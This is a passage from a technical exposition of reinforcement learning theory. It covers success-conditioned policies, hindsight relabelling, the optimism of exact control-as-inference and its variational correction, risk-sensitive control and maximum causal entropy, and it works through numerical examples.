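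Frans and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated tasks in which an agent had to reach a goal. They trained one network to predict actions both with and without the goal, then exaggerated the difference between the two predictions when running it. With $w = 3$, the average success rate was higher than with ordinary conditioning on 17 tasks, lower on three and the same on four. It rose from 4% to 30% on a giant maze, but many of the other differences were small. The improvement required no new data or further training, which fits the view that ordinary conditioning changes the policy too little.

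Stronger conditioning also gives up some of the protection that cautious updates provide. Amin and colleagues report that high weights can push a robot's actions to the edge of what the data contain and make it behave aggressively. They found it easier to get good results by adjusting how much better than average an action had to be to be labeled "good". Brun and Sun see the slowness of ordinary conditioning as partly an advantage, because it avoids drastic changes and never completely drops an action that has some chance of success. An agent that conditions repeatedly can therefore keep gathering evidence about its alternatives.

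### Policy change as a diagnostic

We can use the identity to estimate the gain before deploying the new policy. After training it, we set aside some successful runs and compute the chi-squared divergence between the two policies at each state, using the probabilities of all the actions. We then add up the divergences along each run and average the totals to estimate the relative improvement. This needs no new runs or labels. Using only the recorded actions biases the result, because actions in successful runs already follow the new policy's distribution.

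In the two-armed example, the measured change would be 0.0001, so a user could see that the new policy is barely worth deploying. This is what Russo means by a method that fails "observably".

The identity assumes that the success label is faithful and that the new policy is the exact conditional distribution. A trained policy only approximates that distribution, and the measured change includes its errors. Suppose we train a policy on 100 successful pulls from the two-armed example. The share of each arm in the sample has a standard error of five percentage points, so the learned policy could easily pull the worse arm 55% of the time. Its measured change would be 0.01, so the identity would give a success rate of 0.505, but the actual rate would be 0.4995, slightly worse than the prior's.

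Russo bounds the effect of such errors. If the dynamics are deterministic and the learned policy's prediction loss on successful runs exceeds the minimum by $\Delta$, its success rate differs from the exact policy's by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$. For example, an excess of 0.02 per run allows a difference of up to ten percentage points. Random dynamics can make the bound looser. Russo considers it an open question how well measured change predicts improvement in large-scale training.

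A small change can also be misleading, because it may mean either that the policy's actions don't affect success or that the network never learned which actions work better. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) compares the gradients that an advantage-conditioned policy receives from correct labels and from random ones. They pointed in almost the same direction, which suggests that the network got little training signal to use the labels and learned to ignore them. Directly estimating success rates for a few actions would help tell which explanation is right.

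### Data that serve many goals

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that imitating actions according to the outcomes they led to can make a policy worse, even with unlimited data and a perfect learner. This seems to contradict Russo's conclusion.

They studied agents that pursue many goals. Such an agent receives a goal, acts, and often ends up somewhere else. With hindsight relabelling, the training program then treats the run as a successful example of reaching wherever the agent ended up. For example, if a robot was supposed to go left but went right, its run becomes an example of how to go right. The program discards the original instruction and trains a policy to predict actions from the state and the outcome.

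Eysenbach and colleagues break this procedure into two steps. The first averages the policies for all the goals into one:

$$\bar{\pi}_0(a \mid s) = \sum_e p(e \mid s)\,\pi_0(a \mid s,e)$$

Here $e$ is the goal the agent was given, and $p(e \mid s)$ is how often it was pursuing that goal when in state $s$. The second step conditions this average policy on reaching a particular goal, which improves it, as in Russo's theorem. But the averaging may already have lowered performance by more than conditioning can raise it.

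For example, suppose there are two equally common goals and two actions. Left reaches goal 1 with probability 60% and goal 2 with probability 40%, and right does the opposite. The agent initially picks the better action for its goal 80% of the time, so it succeeds 56% of the time. Averaging its policies for the two goals gives even odds for each action and a success rate of 50%. Conditioning on reaching goal 1 then raises the probability of left to 60% and the success rate to 52%, which is better than the average policy but worse than the agent's original policy.

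The loss is about 13% in the counterexample by Eysenbach and colleagues, which has one state, a continuous range of actions and two equally likely tasks. They also prove that in some environments, each repetition of the procedure makes performance on a task worse. Ghosh and colleagues had earlier proved that a method of this kind maximizes a lower bound on success at reaching goals. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are only limited guarantees that this bound is close to the true value, so the proof doesn't rule out such losses.

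Averaging is harmful when agents with different goals visit the same states but need to act differently there. It is harmless when the goals require similar actions, and it has no effect when the agents never visit the same states.

### Undoing the average

The fix that Eysenbach and colleagues propose is to train a second policy, $\pi_N(a \mid s)$, that predicts actions without seeing any outcome. This policy learns the average. Dividing by it leaves a quantity proportional to each action's success rate, which can then reweight the original policy for the goal:

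$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s,e) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s,e)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s,e)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}$$

In the example with left and right, the ratio for goal 1 is $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ for left and $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ for right. Weighting the starting policy by these ratios raises the probability of left from 80% to about 86%, and the success rate from 56% to 57%.

In longer tasks, the success rates still describe what happens when the average policy, rather than the policy for the goal in question, makes the later choices. To obtain a guarantee, Eysenbach and colleagues reuse a run for another goal only if the two goals' policies would have produced it with the same probability to within a fraction $\varepsilon$. The final shortfall in return is then at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks rewards at each later step. This bound is weak for long tasks. With $\gamma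 = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 198, although the largest possible return is 1. In their main experiments, they skipped this filter and reused all the data.

The correction still helped where the theory suggested it would. In a simple navigation task where one goal came up nine times as often as the other, ordinary imitation learned to reach only the common goal efficiently, while the corrected method learned to reach both efficiently. On five standard simulated tasks, the median improvement was only 3%. It rose to 149% when the researchers collected data with a policy that usually did not take its top-ranked action, and to 62% when they made the mix of goals less balanced. They suggest that the standard tasks may be "accidentally easy" because their data are close to uniform.

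Relabelling also discards the fact that the agent failed at its original goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) proposes using those failures as negative examples. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, found that adding imitation to a method that learns action values helped only when they limited the imitation to actions that brought the agent closer to its goal. *Learning from Failures* (2026) derives conditions under which training on both successes and failures beats success conditioning for single decisions, but gives counterexamples showing that the advantage does not always carry over to sequences of decisions.

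### Why both results hold

Russo compares the new policy with the policy that generated the data, and conditioning always improves on that policy. This is also true with many goals, where the policy that generated the pooled data is the average across goals. Eysenbach and colleagues compare the new policy with the one the agent was already following for each goal. The user cares about that policy, and it may have been better than the average.

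With only one goal, the two starting points are the same and the conflict disappears. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a user who cares about a single outcome can collect all the data while pursuing it, and the guarantee then applies. Someone with several goals can get the same protection by treating the instruction as part of the state, so that each goal's policy learns only from runs that pursued that goal. However, the agent then can't learn how to reach a goal from runs that reached it while pursuing another, and such reuse was the main attraction of relabelling.

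## Compute the posterior over many steps and find the optimism

Conditioning once on a faithful label never lowers expected return. Control as inference instead uses an exponential label, which can make a policy much worse when outcomes are random. Working through the calculation one step at a time shows where the policy gets worse.

### From rewards to success variables

Control as inference gives every step its own success variable, $O_t$. Levine sets its probability to the exponential of the reward:

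$$P(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t,a_t))$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so rewards must be zero or less. This is a mild condition, because subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward doesn't change the posterior. A step with reward 0 then always succeeds, and a step with reward −5 succeeds 0.7% of the time. Rawat calls the exponential form a modelling assumption, chosen so that the posterior matches a known kind of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness as well as return.

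The run as a whole succeeds if every step does. Multiplying the steps' success probabilities adds up the rewards in the exponent, so the posterior over trajectories is

$$p(\tau \mid O) \propto \Big[p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp(R(\tau))$$

The term in brackets is the trajectory's prior probability, which is reweighted by the exponential of the trajectory's return. Russo contrasts this with conditioning on a hard success event at the end of a run. With the exponential weighting, every run counts to some degree, but a run with a return of −20 gets only about two billionths of the weight of a run with a return of 0.

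### Working backwards

A long task has too many trajectories to list, but the policy depends only on the probability of success from each state onwards, which an algorithm can compute by working backwards from the last step. Let $m_t(s,a)$ be the probability that every step from $t$ to $T$ succeeds if the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Let $m_t(s)$ be the same probability before the agent has chosen an action. These probabilities are called backward messages because the algorithm passes them from each step to the one before.

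1. At the last step, only one reward remains, so $m_T(s,a) = \exp(r(s,a))$.
2. Averaging over the prior policy's actions gives the message for a state: $m_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,m_t(s,a)$.
3. For the step before, multiply the success probability of the current step by the average message of the next state:

$$m_t(s,a) = \exp(r(s,a))\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,m_{t+1}(s')$$

4. Repeat the second and third steps until the first decision.

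Bayes' rule then gives the policy as $\pi_0(a \mid s)\,m_t(s,a)/m_t(s)$. This is the success-conditioned policy from before, except that success now means success at every remaining step.

Logarithms make the connection with reward clearer. In this section, write

$$Q_t(s,a) = \log m_t(s,a), \qquad V_t(s) = \log m_t(s)$$

These are logarithms of success probabilities, measured in units of reward, whereas the previous section used the same letters for the probabilities themselves. The second step of the algorithm becomes

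$$V_t(s) = \log\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\exp(Q_t(s,a))$$

Levine calls these quantities soft values, because this formula behaves like a blurred maximum. When one action has a much higher $Q$ than the rest, that action almost entirely determines $V$. The policy is now

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big)$$

Levine's tutorial assumes a uniform prior without loss of generality, because the reward can absorb any other prior. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) derives the same formula with the behaviour policy as the prior.

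### The exact backup

A backup is a formula that computes an action's value from the values of the states it can lead to. Taking the logarithm of the third step gives the backup for the exact posterior:

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp(V_{t+1}(s'))\big]$$

If the dynamics are deterministic, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, which leaves the ordinary backup, $Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s')$.

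If several next states are possible, the ordinary backup would add the average of their values, $\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s')]$. The exact backup exponentiates first, as in the earlier one-step bet, so the best next state can dominate the result. By Jensen's inequality, the outcome is never lower than the ordinary average. If the best next state has value $V_{\max}$ and probability $p$, then

$$V_{\max} - \log\frac{1}{p} \;\le\; \log\mathbb{E}[\exp V] \;\le\; V_{\max}$$

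So the exact backup deducts at most $\log(1/p)$ from the value of the best case, where $p$ is the probability of that case, however bad the other cases are. If the best case has a one-in-ten chance, the backup deducts at most 2.3 units of reward, and if it has a one-in-a-million chance, at most 13.8. Levine describes the resulting values as optimistic, and Rawat calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference and "not a feature".

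### A worked example

An agent chooses between two actions, and neither gives an immediate reward. The risky action leads to a future return of 0 with probability 0.1 and −20 with probability 0.9. The safe action leads to a return of −5. The prior policy picks each action half the time.

The risky action's expected return is $0.9 \times (-20) = -18$. The exact backup scores it at

$$\log\big(0.1\,e^{0} + 0.9\,e^{-20}\big) \approx \log 0.1 \approx -2.3$$

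The safe action involves no chance, so its score is its true return of −5. With equal prior probabilities, the posterior probability of the risky action is

$$\frac{e^{-2.3}}{e^{-2.3}+e^{-5}} \approx \frac{0.1}{0.1067} \approx 0.94$$

Conditioning on success lowers the expected return from −11.5 under the prior policy to −17.2. But the average return in the posterior is −0.3, because the posterior consists almost entirely of runs in which the gamble succeeded. Given success and the risky action, the chance of the bad outcome is about one in 54 million.

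The size of the possible loss hardly affects the choice. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −20, the risky action's expected return would fall to −900, but its score would still be −2.3. It would score below the safe action only if the chance of the good outcome fell below $e^{-5}$, or about 1 in 148.

The optimism also affects earlier decisions. Suppose that one step earlier, the agent could stay out for a return of −3 or enter and face this choice. Staying out is better, since entering gives an expected return of at most −5. But the message for entering is the average of 0.1 and 0.0067, and its logarithm is −2.9, slightly above the −3 for staying out. With a prior that enters half the time, the posterior enters 52% of the time and then usually gambles. The posterior's expected return is −10.3, compared with −7.25 for the prior policy.

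### Bent transition probabilities

The extra value comes from changed beliefs about the environment. Applying Bayes' rule to the next state gives

$$P(s' \mid s,a,O) = P(s' \mid s,a)\,\frac{\exp(V_{t+1}(s'))}{\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(V_{t+1})\big]}$$

The fraction raises the probability of good next states and lowers that of bad ones. The influence over the dynamics that the agent seems to have is not free, as Levine explains: it pays a penalty for moving them away from the truth. For a single step, the exact backup's second term satisfies

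$$\log\mathbb{E}_{P}[\exp V] = \max_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[V] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, P)\Big\}$$

where $P$ is the true distribution over next states and $q$ is any distribution the agent might like to have instead. To see why, write $P_O$ for the bent distribution. Substituting its formula shows that the quantity in braces equals $\log\mathbb{E}_P[\exp V] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, P_O)$, which is largest when $q = P_O$.

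In the example, the agent can choose its odds of the good outcome at these prices:

| Chosen chance of the good outcome | Expected return at those odds | Price (KL divergence) | Return minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the true odds) | −18 | 0 | −18 |
| 0.5 | −10 | 0.51 | −10.5 |
| 0.9 | −2 | 1.76 | −3.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.30 | −2.3 |

Under the posterior, the lucky outcome is nearly certain, because that gives the best trade-off between higher reward and departure from the true odds. The true odds don't change, however, so an agent that takes the risky action still gets −20 nine times in ten.

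*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding penalty for a whole task. It is the sum of the KL divergences of the starting state and of every transition, divided by the reward scale $\beta$. Each unit of divergence therefore subtracts one unit of reward at $\beta = 1$ and ten at $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty for any change to the dynamics grows without bound, so only the true dynamics remain.

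Distorted outcome probabilities don't necessarily lead to a bad choice. Suppose the success label is faithful instead, so that a return of 0 always counts as success and −20 always counts as failure. The risky action then succeeds 10% of the time and the safe action 75%. Given success and the risky action, the good outcome is again certain. But the posterior probability of the risky action is only 12%, and the expected return rises from −11.5 to −6.5.

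Conditioning on success changes the transition probabilities by almost the same amount under both labels, but the safe action's probability of success differs greatly. Under the exponential label, its return of −5 has a 0.7% probability of success, so a one-in-ten chance of a perfect result looks about 15 times as good. Under the faithful label, the same return has a 75% probability of success, so the gamble looks much worse than the safe action.

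### Lucky states and likely states

Conditioning produces a distribution over states as well as actions, and it is easy to mistake this for a forecast. In the example, the probability of reaching the bad outcome is

- 45% under the prior policy;
- about 1 in 58 million in the posterior;
- 84% when the success-conditioned policy acts in the real environment.

Conditioning has nearly doubled the frequency of the bad outcome, but someone who checked the new policy for danger by looking at the posterior would conclude that the outcome almost never happens.

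A proper forecast runs forwards. Start with the true distribution of starting states, apply the new policy's action probabilities, move to the next state with the true transition probabilities, and repeat:

$$f_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} f_t(s)\,\pi_+(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

Here $f_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues propose a planning algorithm that keeps the two distributions separate. For a task with a single reward at the end, its forward messages give the probability of reaching each state under the chosen policy and the true dynamics. Multiplying them by the backward messages shifts the weight towards states from which success is likely.

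The difference also matters for training, because a network that learns from runs weighted by $\exp(R)$ gets almost no signal about how to act after bad luck. If the task continued after the bad outcome, the agent would spend much of its time in the states it had been trained on least.

### The link to risk-sensitive control

Control engineers already had a name for this objective. Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues trace it in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) to Jacobson's work on risk-sensitive control, in which a controller minimizes an exponential function of cost. Rewritten for rewards, the objective is the certainty equivalent of the exponential label, and its backup is

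$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta V_{t+1}(s')}\big]$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the exact backup. A negative $\beta$ would make the agent risk-averse.

The earlier approximation adds $\beta/2$ times the variance to the mean return. The risky action's return has a variance of 36, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the approximation gives it a score of $-18 + 0.05 \times 36 = -16.2$, while the exact formula gives $-15.1$. The safe action now ranks first under both. At $\beta = 1$, the approximation would give 0 instead of $-2.3$, so it is reliable only when $\beta$ is small enough for the spread of returns.

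| Reward scale $\beta$ | Score of the risky action | Probability of choosing it | Expected return of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.3 | 94% | −17.2 |
| 0.46 | −5.0 | 50% | −11.5 |
| 0.16 | −12.4 | 23% | −8.0 |
| 0.1 | −15.1 | 27% | −8.5 |
| 0.01 | −17.8 | 47% | −11.1 |

The best $\beta$ is about 0.16, and even at that value the policy gambles nearly a quarter of the time. As in the earlier bet, lowering $\beta$ reduces the optimism but also weakens the preference for higher-scoring actions, because $\beta$ controls both.

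Optimism can take a subtler form than gambling. Watson and colleagues point out that in the standard control problem with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, a risk-sensitive controller depends on the amount of noise, while the ordinary controller does not. Suppose the state is $x$ away from the target, the environment then adds noise with a variance of 1, and the cost is half the square of the resulting deviation. The true expected cost is $x^2/2$ plus a constant. The exact backup at $\beta = 1$ gives $x^2/4$ plus a constant, which halves the apparent benefit of correcting the deviation. The controller therefore corrects less than it should, as though the noise were likely to push the state back towards the target.

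### What the exact posterior optimizes

The posterior policy also differs from an ordinary risk-seeking policy. It takes the risky action 94% of the time, whereas an agent that maximized $\mathbb{E}[\exp(R)]$ would always take it. *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) identifies an objective that explains the difference.

They look for a policy whose trajectories, under the true dynamics, come as close as possible to the exact posterior. To measure closeness they use the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. With a uniform prior, and rewards in place of their costs, minimizing the divergence amounts to maximizing

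$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big], \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

The parameter $\lambda$ selects the member of the family. The term $-\log\pi$ is large when the policy takes an action it rarely takes, so it favours policies that spread their choices. For small $\lambda$, the objective is roughly the mean of the sum plus $\lambda/2$ times its variance. The best policy uses the backup

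$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda V_{t+1}(s')}\big]$$

As $\lambda$ approaches 1, this becomes the exact backup and the best policy approaches the posterior policy. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, it becomes a backup that averages the next states' values, and the objective becomes expected return plus entropy. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues reach a matching result by another route, showing that exact inference solves a risk-seeking problem in which the bonus for randomness has weight $1/\beta$.

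The posterior is only a limiting case. If $\lambda$ equals 1, the policy cancels out of the objective, which for a single decision reads

$$\log\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{e^{r(a)}}{\pi(a)} = \log\sum_a e^{r(a)}$$

The exact posterior is the limit of a sequence of best policies, each for a slightly less risk-seeking objective. But the limiting objective does not distinguish the posterior from other policies, because every policy that gives each action some probability has the same score under it. When dynamics are random, the posterior also does not generally maximize expected return, with or without an entropy bonus.

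Unlike $\beta$, $\lambda$ changes only how the agent treats chance events. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the rewards left at full scale, the risky action again scores −15.1, but the policy now chooses it only about four times in 100,000.

Ito and Kashima also tested how robust such policies are to change. They trained controllers with different values of $\lambda$, including negative, risk-averse ones, on a simulated pendulum of length 1, then lengthened it to 1.25 and 1.5 without retraining. Performance had been similar during training, but the more risk-seeking a controller was, the worse it performed on the longer pendulum. The evidence is limited because they tested one selected controller per setting on one simple task. Training also failed when $\lambda$ was further than 0.03 from zero, so the experiment gives little direct evidence about the exact posterior, where $\lambda$ approaches 1.

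### When risk-seeking is wanted

*Deep symbolic regression* (Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to propose mathematical formulas that fit a dataset. As in code optimization, only the best result counts, because the user needs just one good formula. Ordinary training instead maximizes the average quality of the proposals, a mismatch the team calls the "expectation problem".

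They updated the network using only the highest-scoring fraction of each batch, which maximizes the average score within that fraction. The method recovered the exact formulas behind benchmark datasets more often than several alternatives, including the commercial program Eureqa. *A machine learning framework for uncovering stochastic nonlinear dynamics from noisy data* (2026) still uses it, training on the top 5% of candidate formulas.

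In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on one problem at a time to maximize the exponential objective itself, $\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(\beta R)]$. They sampled 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, for about $500 per problem. They note that a policy with a very low expected reward is acceptable if it beats the best known solution once. Their program for one computation on a graphics processor took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human-written program. They also slightly improved the best known bound for Erdős' minimum overlap problem, a question in combinatorics, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Their method also restarted from promising earlier solutions, so these results don't show how much the exponential objective contributed.

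*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on this method, notes that the objective divided by $\beta$ approaches the maximum reward as $\beta$ grows. In practice, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a large $\beta$ made early training unstable, while a small one gave too little signal later, when improvements had become tiny.

They therefore adjusted $\beta$ for each starting solution to keep the weights on the attempts at a fixed KL divergence from equal weights. In the later work this divergence is $\ln 2$, which is what you would get by ignoring half the attempts and weighting the rest equally. *CURIO* (2026), a paper on another discovery method, warns that a large $\beta$ may also stop a search from exploring directions that score poorly at first but could lead to better solutions.

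A failed attempt in these searches uses only computing time. If the agent in the worked example could also discard its failures, even the risky action would be worth taking, because the best of 14 attempts averages about −4.6, slightly better than the safe action's −5. An agent that has to accept the result of every attempt averages −18 from the risky action.

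## Correct the inference by holding the dynamics fixed

The exact posterior leads the agent to gamble because conditioning on success changes the odds of the gamble as well as the agent's choices. Levine keeps the odds fixed by searching for the distribution closest to the exact posterior among those an agent could actually produce. This is a form of variational inference, which replaces a distribution with the closest member of a more limited family. Statisticians usually limit the family to make a calculation feasible, but Levine limits it to keep the agent from assuming better odds than it has.

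### The transition terms cancel

The candidate distributions keep the true starting state and the true transitions, and leave only the policy $\pi$ free:

$$q(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$$

To compare $q$ with the exact posterior, write the probability of success as an average over $q$ and apply Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

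$$\log P(O) = \log \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{p(\tau,O)}{q(\tau)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\tau,O) - \log q(\tau)\big]$$

Statisticians call the right-hand side the evidence lower bound. It is smaller than the left-hand side by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p(\tau \mid O))$, so raising the bound brings $q$ closer to the exact posterior.

At a reward scale of 1, the two logarithms are

$$\log p(\tau,O) = \log p(s_1) + \sum_t \big[\log\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t) + \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t) + r(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

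$$\log q(\tau) = \log p(s_1) + \sum_t \big[\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The terms for the starting state and the transitions appear in both, so they disappear on subtraction. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The agent now maximizes expected return under the true dynamics, minus a penalty for departing from the prior policy. If the prior is uniform over $N$ actions, the divergence in each state equals $\log N$ minus the policy's entropy in that state, so the objective is expected return plus the policy's entropy, apart from a constant.

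The best policy again comes from working backwards. At the last step, the agent has to maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) - \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right] = V_T(s) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\,e^{r - V_T}\big)$$

with $V_T(s) = \log\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)}$. The divergence is zero when the policy equals $\pi_0\,e^{r-V_T}$, so that is the best choice and $V_T(s)$ is its value. One step earlier, the next state comes from the true dynamics whatever the agent would prefer. The later steps therefore contribute a plain average:

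$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

The formulas for $V$ and the policy are the same as in the exact calculation, but the backup now averages the values of the next states without exponentiating them first. In the earlier control problem, where noise with variance 1 followed a deviation of $x$, the exact backup gave a cost of $x^2/4$ plus a constant. The corrected backup gives $x^2/2$ plus a constant, so the cost again reflects the full benefit of correcting the deviation.

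An agent that learns by acting holds the dynamics fixed without extra work, because its runs take place in the real environment and their transitions have the true frequencies. Levine shows how to improve the policy from sampled runs, after subtracting the log-probability of each action from its reward. Someone who plans with a predictive model has to query it for the next state given the current state and action, without also conditioning on success.

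### The bet after the correction

The risky action in the worked example led to 0 with probability 0.1 and to −20 otherwise, while the safe action led to −5. The corrected backup scores the risky action at its expected return, −18. Its probability is

$$\frac{e^{-18}}{e^{-18}+e^{-5}} \approx 0.0000023$$

or about two in a million, compared with 94% under the exact posterior. The policy's expected return is −5.00003, where the exact posterior's policy averaged −17.2.

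The size of the possible loss matters again. If the bad outcome were −1,000, the probability of gambling would fall to about $e^{-895}$. With the original loss, the risky action is more likely to be chosen only when its good outcome has a chance above 75%, the point where its expected return exceeds −5. Under the exact posterior, a chance of 1 in 148 was enough to make the risky action the more likely choice.

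The correction also improves earlier decisions. When the agent could first choose to stay out for a return of −3, it entered 52% of the time under the exact posterior. Under the corrected policy, it enters 6% of the time, and its expected return rises from −10.3 to −3.13.

### What the entropy bonus costs

That remaining 6% is a mistake, since entering can never return more than −5 on average. It comes from the bonus for randomness, or more generally from the penalty for leaving the prior. With a reward scale of $\beta$, dividing the objective by $\beta$ gives

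$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\Big]$$

so the penalty vanishes as $\beta$ grows and the agent approaches pure maximization. The loss has a simple limit. The corrected policy scores at least as well on this objective as the best policy $\pi^*$ does, and its own penalty is not negative. Its expected return can therefore fall short of the best by at most $1/\beta$ times the total divergence of $\pi^*$ from the prior. If the prior takes the best action half the time at each of ten steps, the divergence is $10\log 2 \approx 6.9$. At $\beta = 100$, the shortfall is then at most 0.07.

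In the bet, raising $\beta$ has opposite effects on the two procedures:

| Reward scale $\beta$ | Risky action, exact posterior | Risky action, true dynamics | Expected return, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47% | 47% | −11.1 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 21% | −7.8 |
| 0.16 | 23% | 11% | −6.4 |
| 0.46 | 50% | 0.25% | −5.03 |
| 1 | 94% | 0.0002% | −5.00 |

With the dynamics fixed, the user no longer has to balance optimism against indecision. A high $\beta$ can still make learning harder, as it did in the discovery experiments, and it removes the exploration that a random policy provides.

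The bonus can also make the agent prefer a worse option when states have different numbers of actions. Suppose one door leads to a return of −1 and another leads to a room with ten actions, each with a return of −2. The bonus for choosing evenly among the ten is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, so the room is worth 0.3 and the agent picks the door to it 79% of the time at $\beta = 1$. If the objective instead penalizes divergence from a uniform prior, the room is worth −2 and the agent picks the better door 73% of the time. Levine drops the prior as a constant, which is harmless only when every state has the same number of actions.

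### A success event with no partial credit

Control as inference gives every run some weight. If success means reaching a goal exactly, a failed run has no weight at all, and the bound becomes minus infinity for any policy that sometimes fails. Rudner, Pong and colleagues, in *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021), avoid this by fixing every transition except the last one, which they treat as already observed. For a goal $g$ that the agent must reach at a set time, the objective becomes

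$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log P(g \mid s_t,a_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the last state and action before the deadline. The logarithm acts as a reward that nobody had to design, and it can tell an agent that it is getting close. In the team's simulated robot tasks, an algorithm that builds on this idea learned significantly faster than the alternatives.

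But an average of logarithms heavily penalizes low chances of success. Suppose one action always leads to a 40% chance of reaching the goal, and another leads with equal odds to a 90% chance or a 1% chance. The second is better, with an overall success rate of 45.5%. If the prior chose each action half the time, the restricted objective gives the first a probability of 81%. This lowers the success rate from 42.8% under the prior to about 41%, whereas plain conditioning raises it slightly, to 42.9%. Here the label already tracked what the user cared about, so the choice of action had no optimism to remove.

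### Two kinds of entropy

Researchers who wanted to predict behaviour met the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer infers the reward that an agent seems to pursue from what the agent does. Many rewards and policies can fit the same observations, so the observer needs a rule for choosing among them. One such rule, the principle of maximum entropy, is to choose the most random distribution that matches the known facts, such as how often a driver uses motorways. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied this principle to driving and navigation.

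The result depends on whose randomness the observer maximizes. The entropy of whole trajectories includes both the agent's choices and the environment's chance events:

$$\mathcal{H}(\tau) = \mathcal{H}(s_1) + \sum_t \mathcal{H}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t) + \sum_t \mathcal{H}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Causal entropy includes only the choices, each given what the agent has observed by then:

$$\mathcal{H}(a \,\|\, s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \sum_t \mathcal{H}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

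This is the entropy in Levine's corrected objective. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) uses the decomposition to show when the distinction matters. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is known, the first two parts of the trajectory entropy are zero and the two measures agree. Otherwise, trajectory entropy favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Even if an agent kept the true dynamics, at $\beta = 1$ it would choose an action with ten equally likely results ten times as often as an equally good action with one result.

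The observer makes a stranger error if they let the whole joint distribution vary. For example, suppose an agent must call heads, call tails or pass before someone tosses a fair coin. A correct call returns 0, a wrong call returns −10, and passing returns −2. Calling returns −5 on average, so the agent should pass.

There are six trajectories, one for each pair of action and toss. Maximizing their entropy for a given average return makes each one's probability proportional to an exponential of its return. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 1 for a correct call, $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ for a pass and $e^{-10} \approx 0.00005$ for a wrong call. The agent calls 88% of the time in this distribution, and almost every call is right. The coin still lands heads half the time overall, so checking only its average odds would not reveal a problem. But the call is now correlated with the toss, as though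 the agent knew the result in advance.

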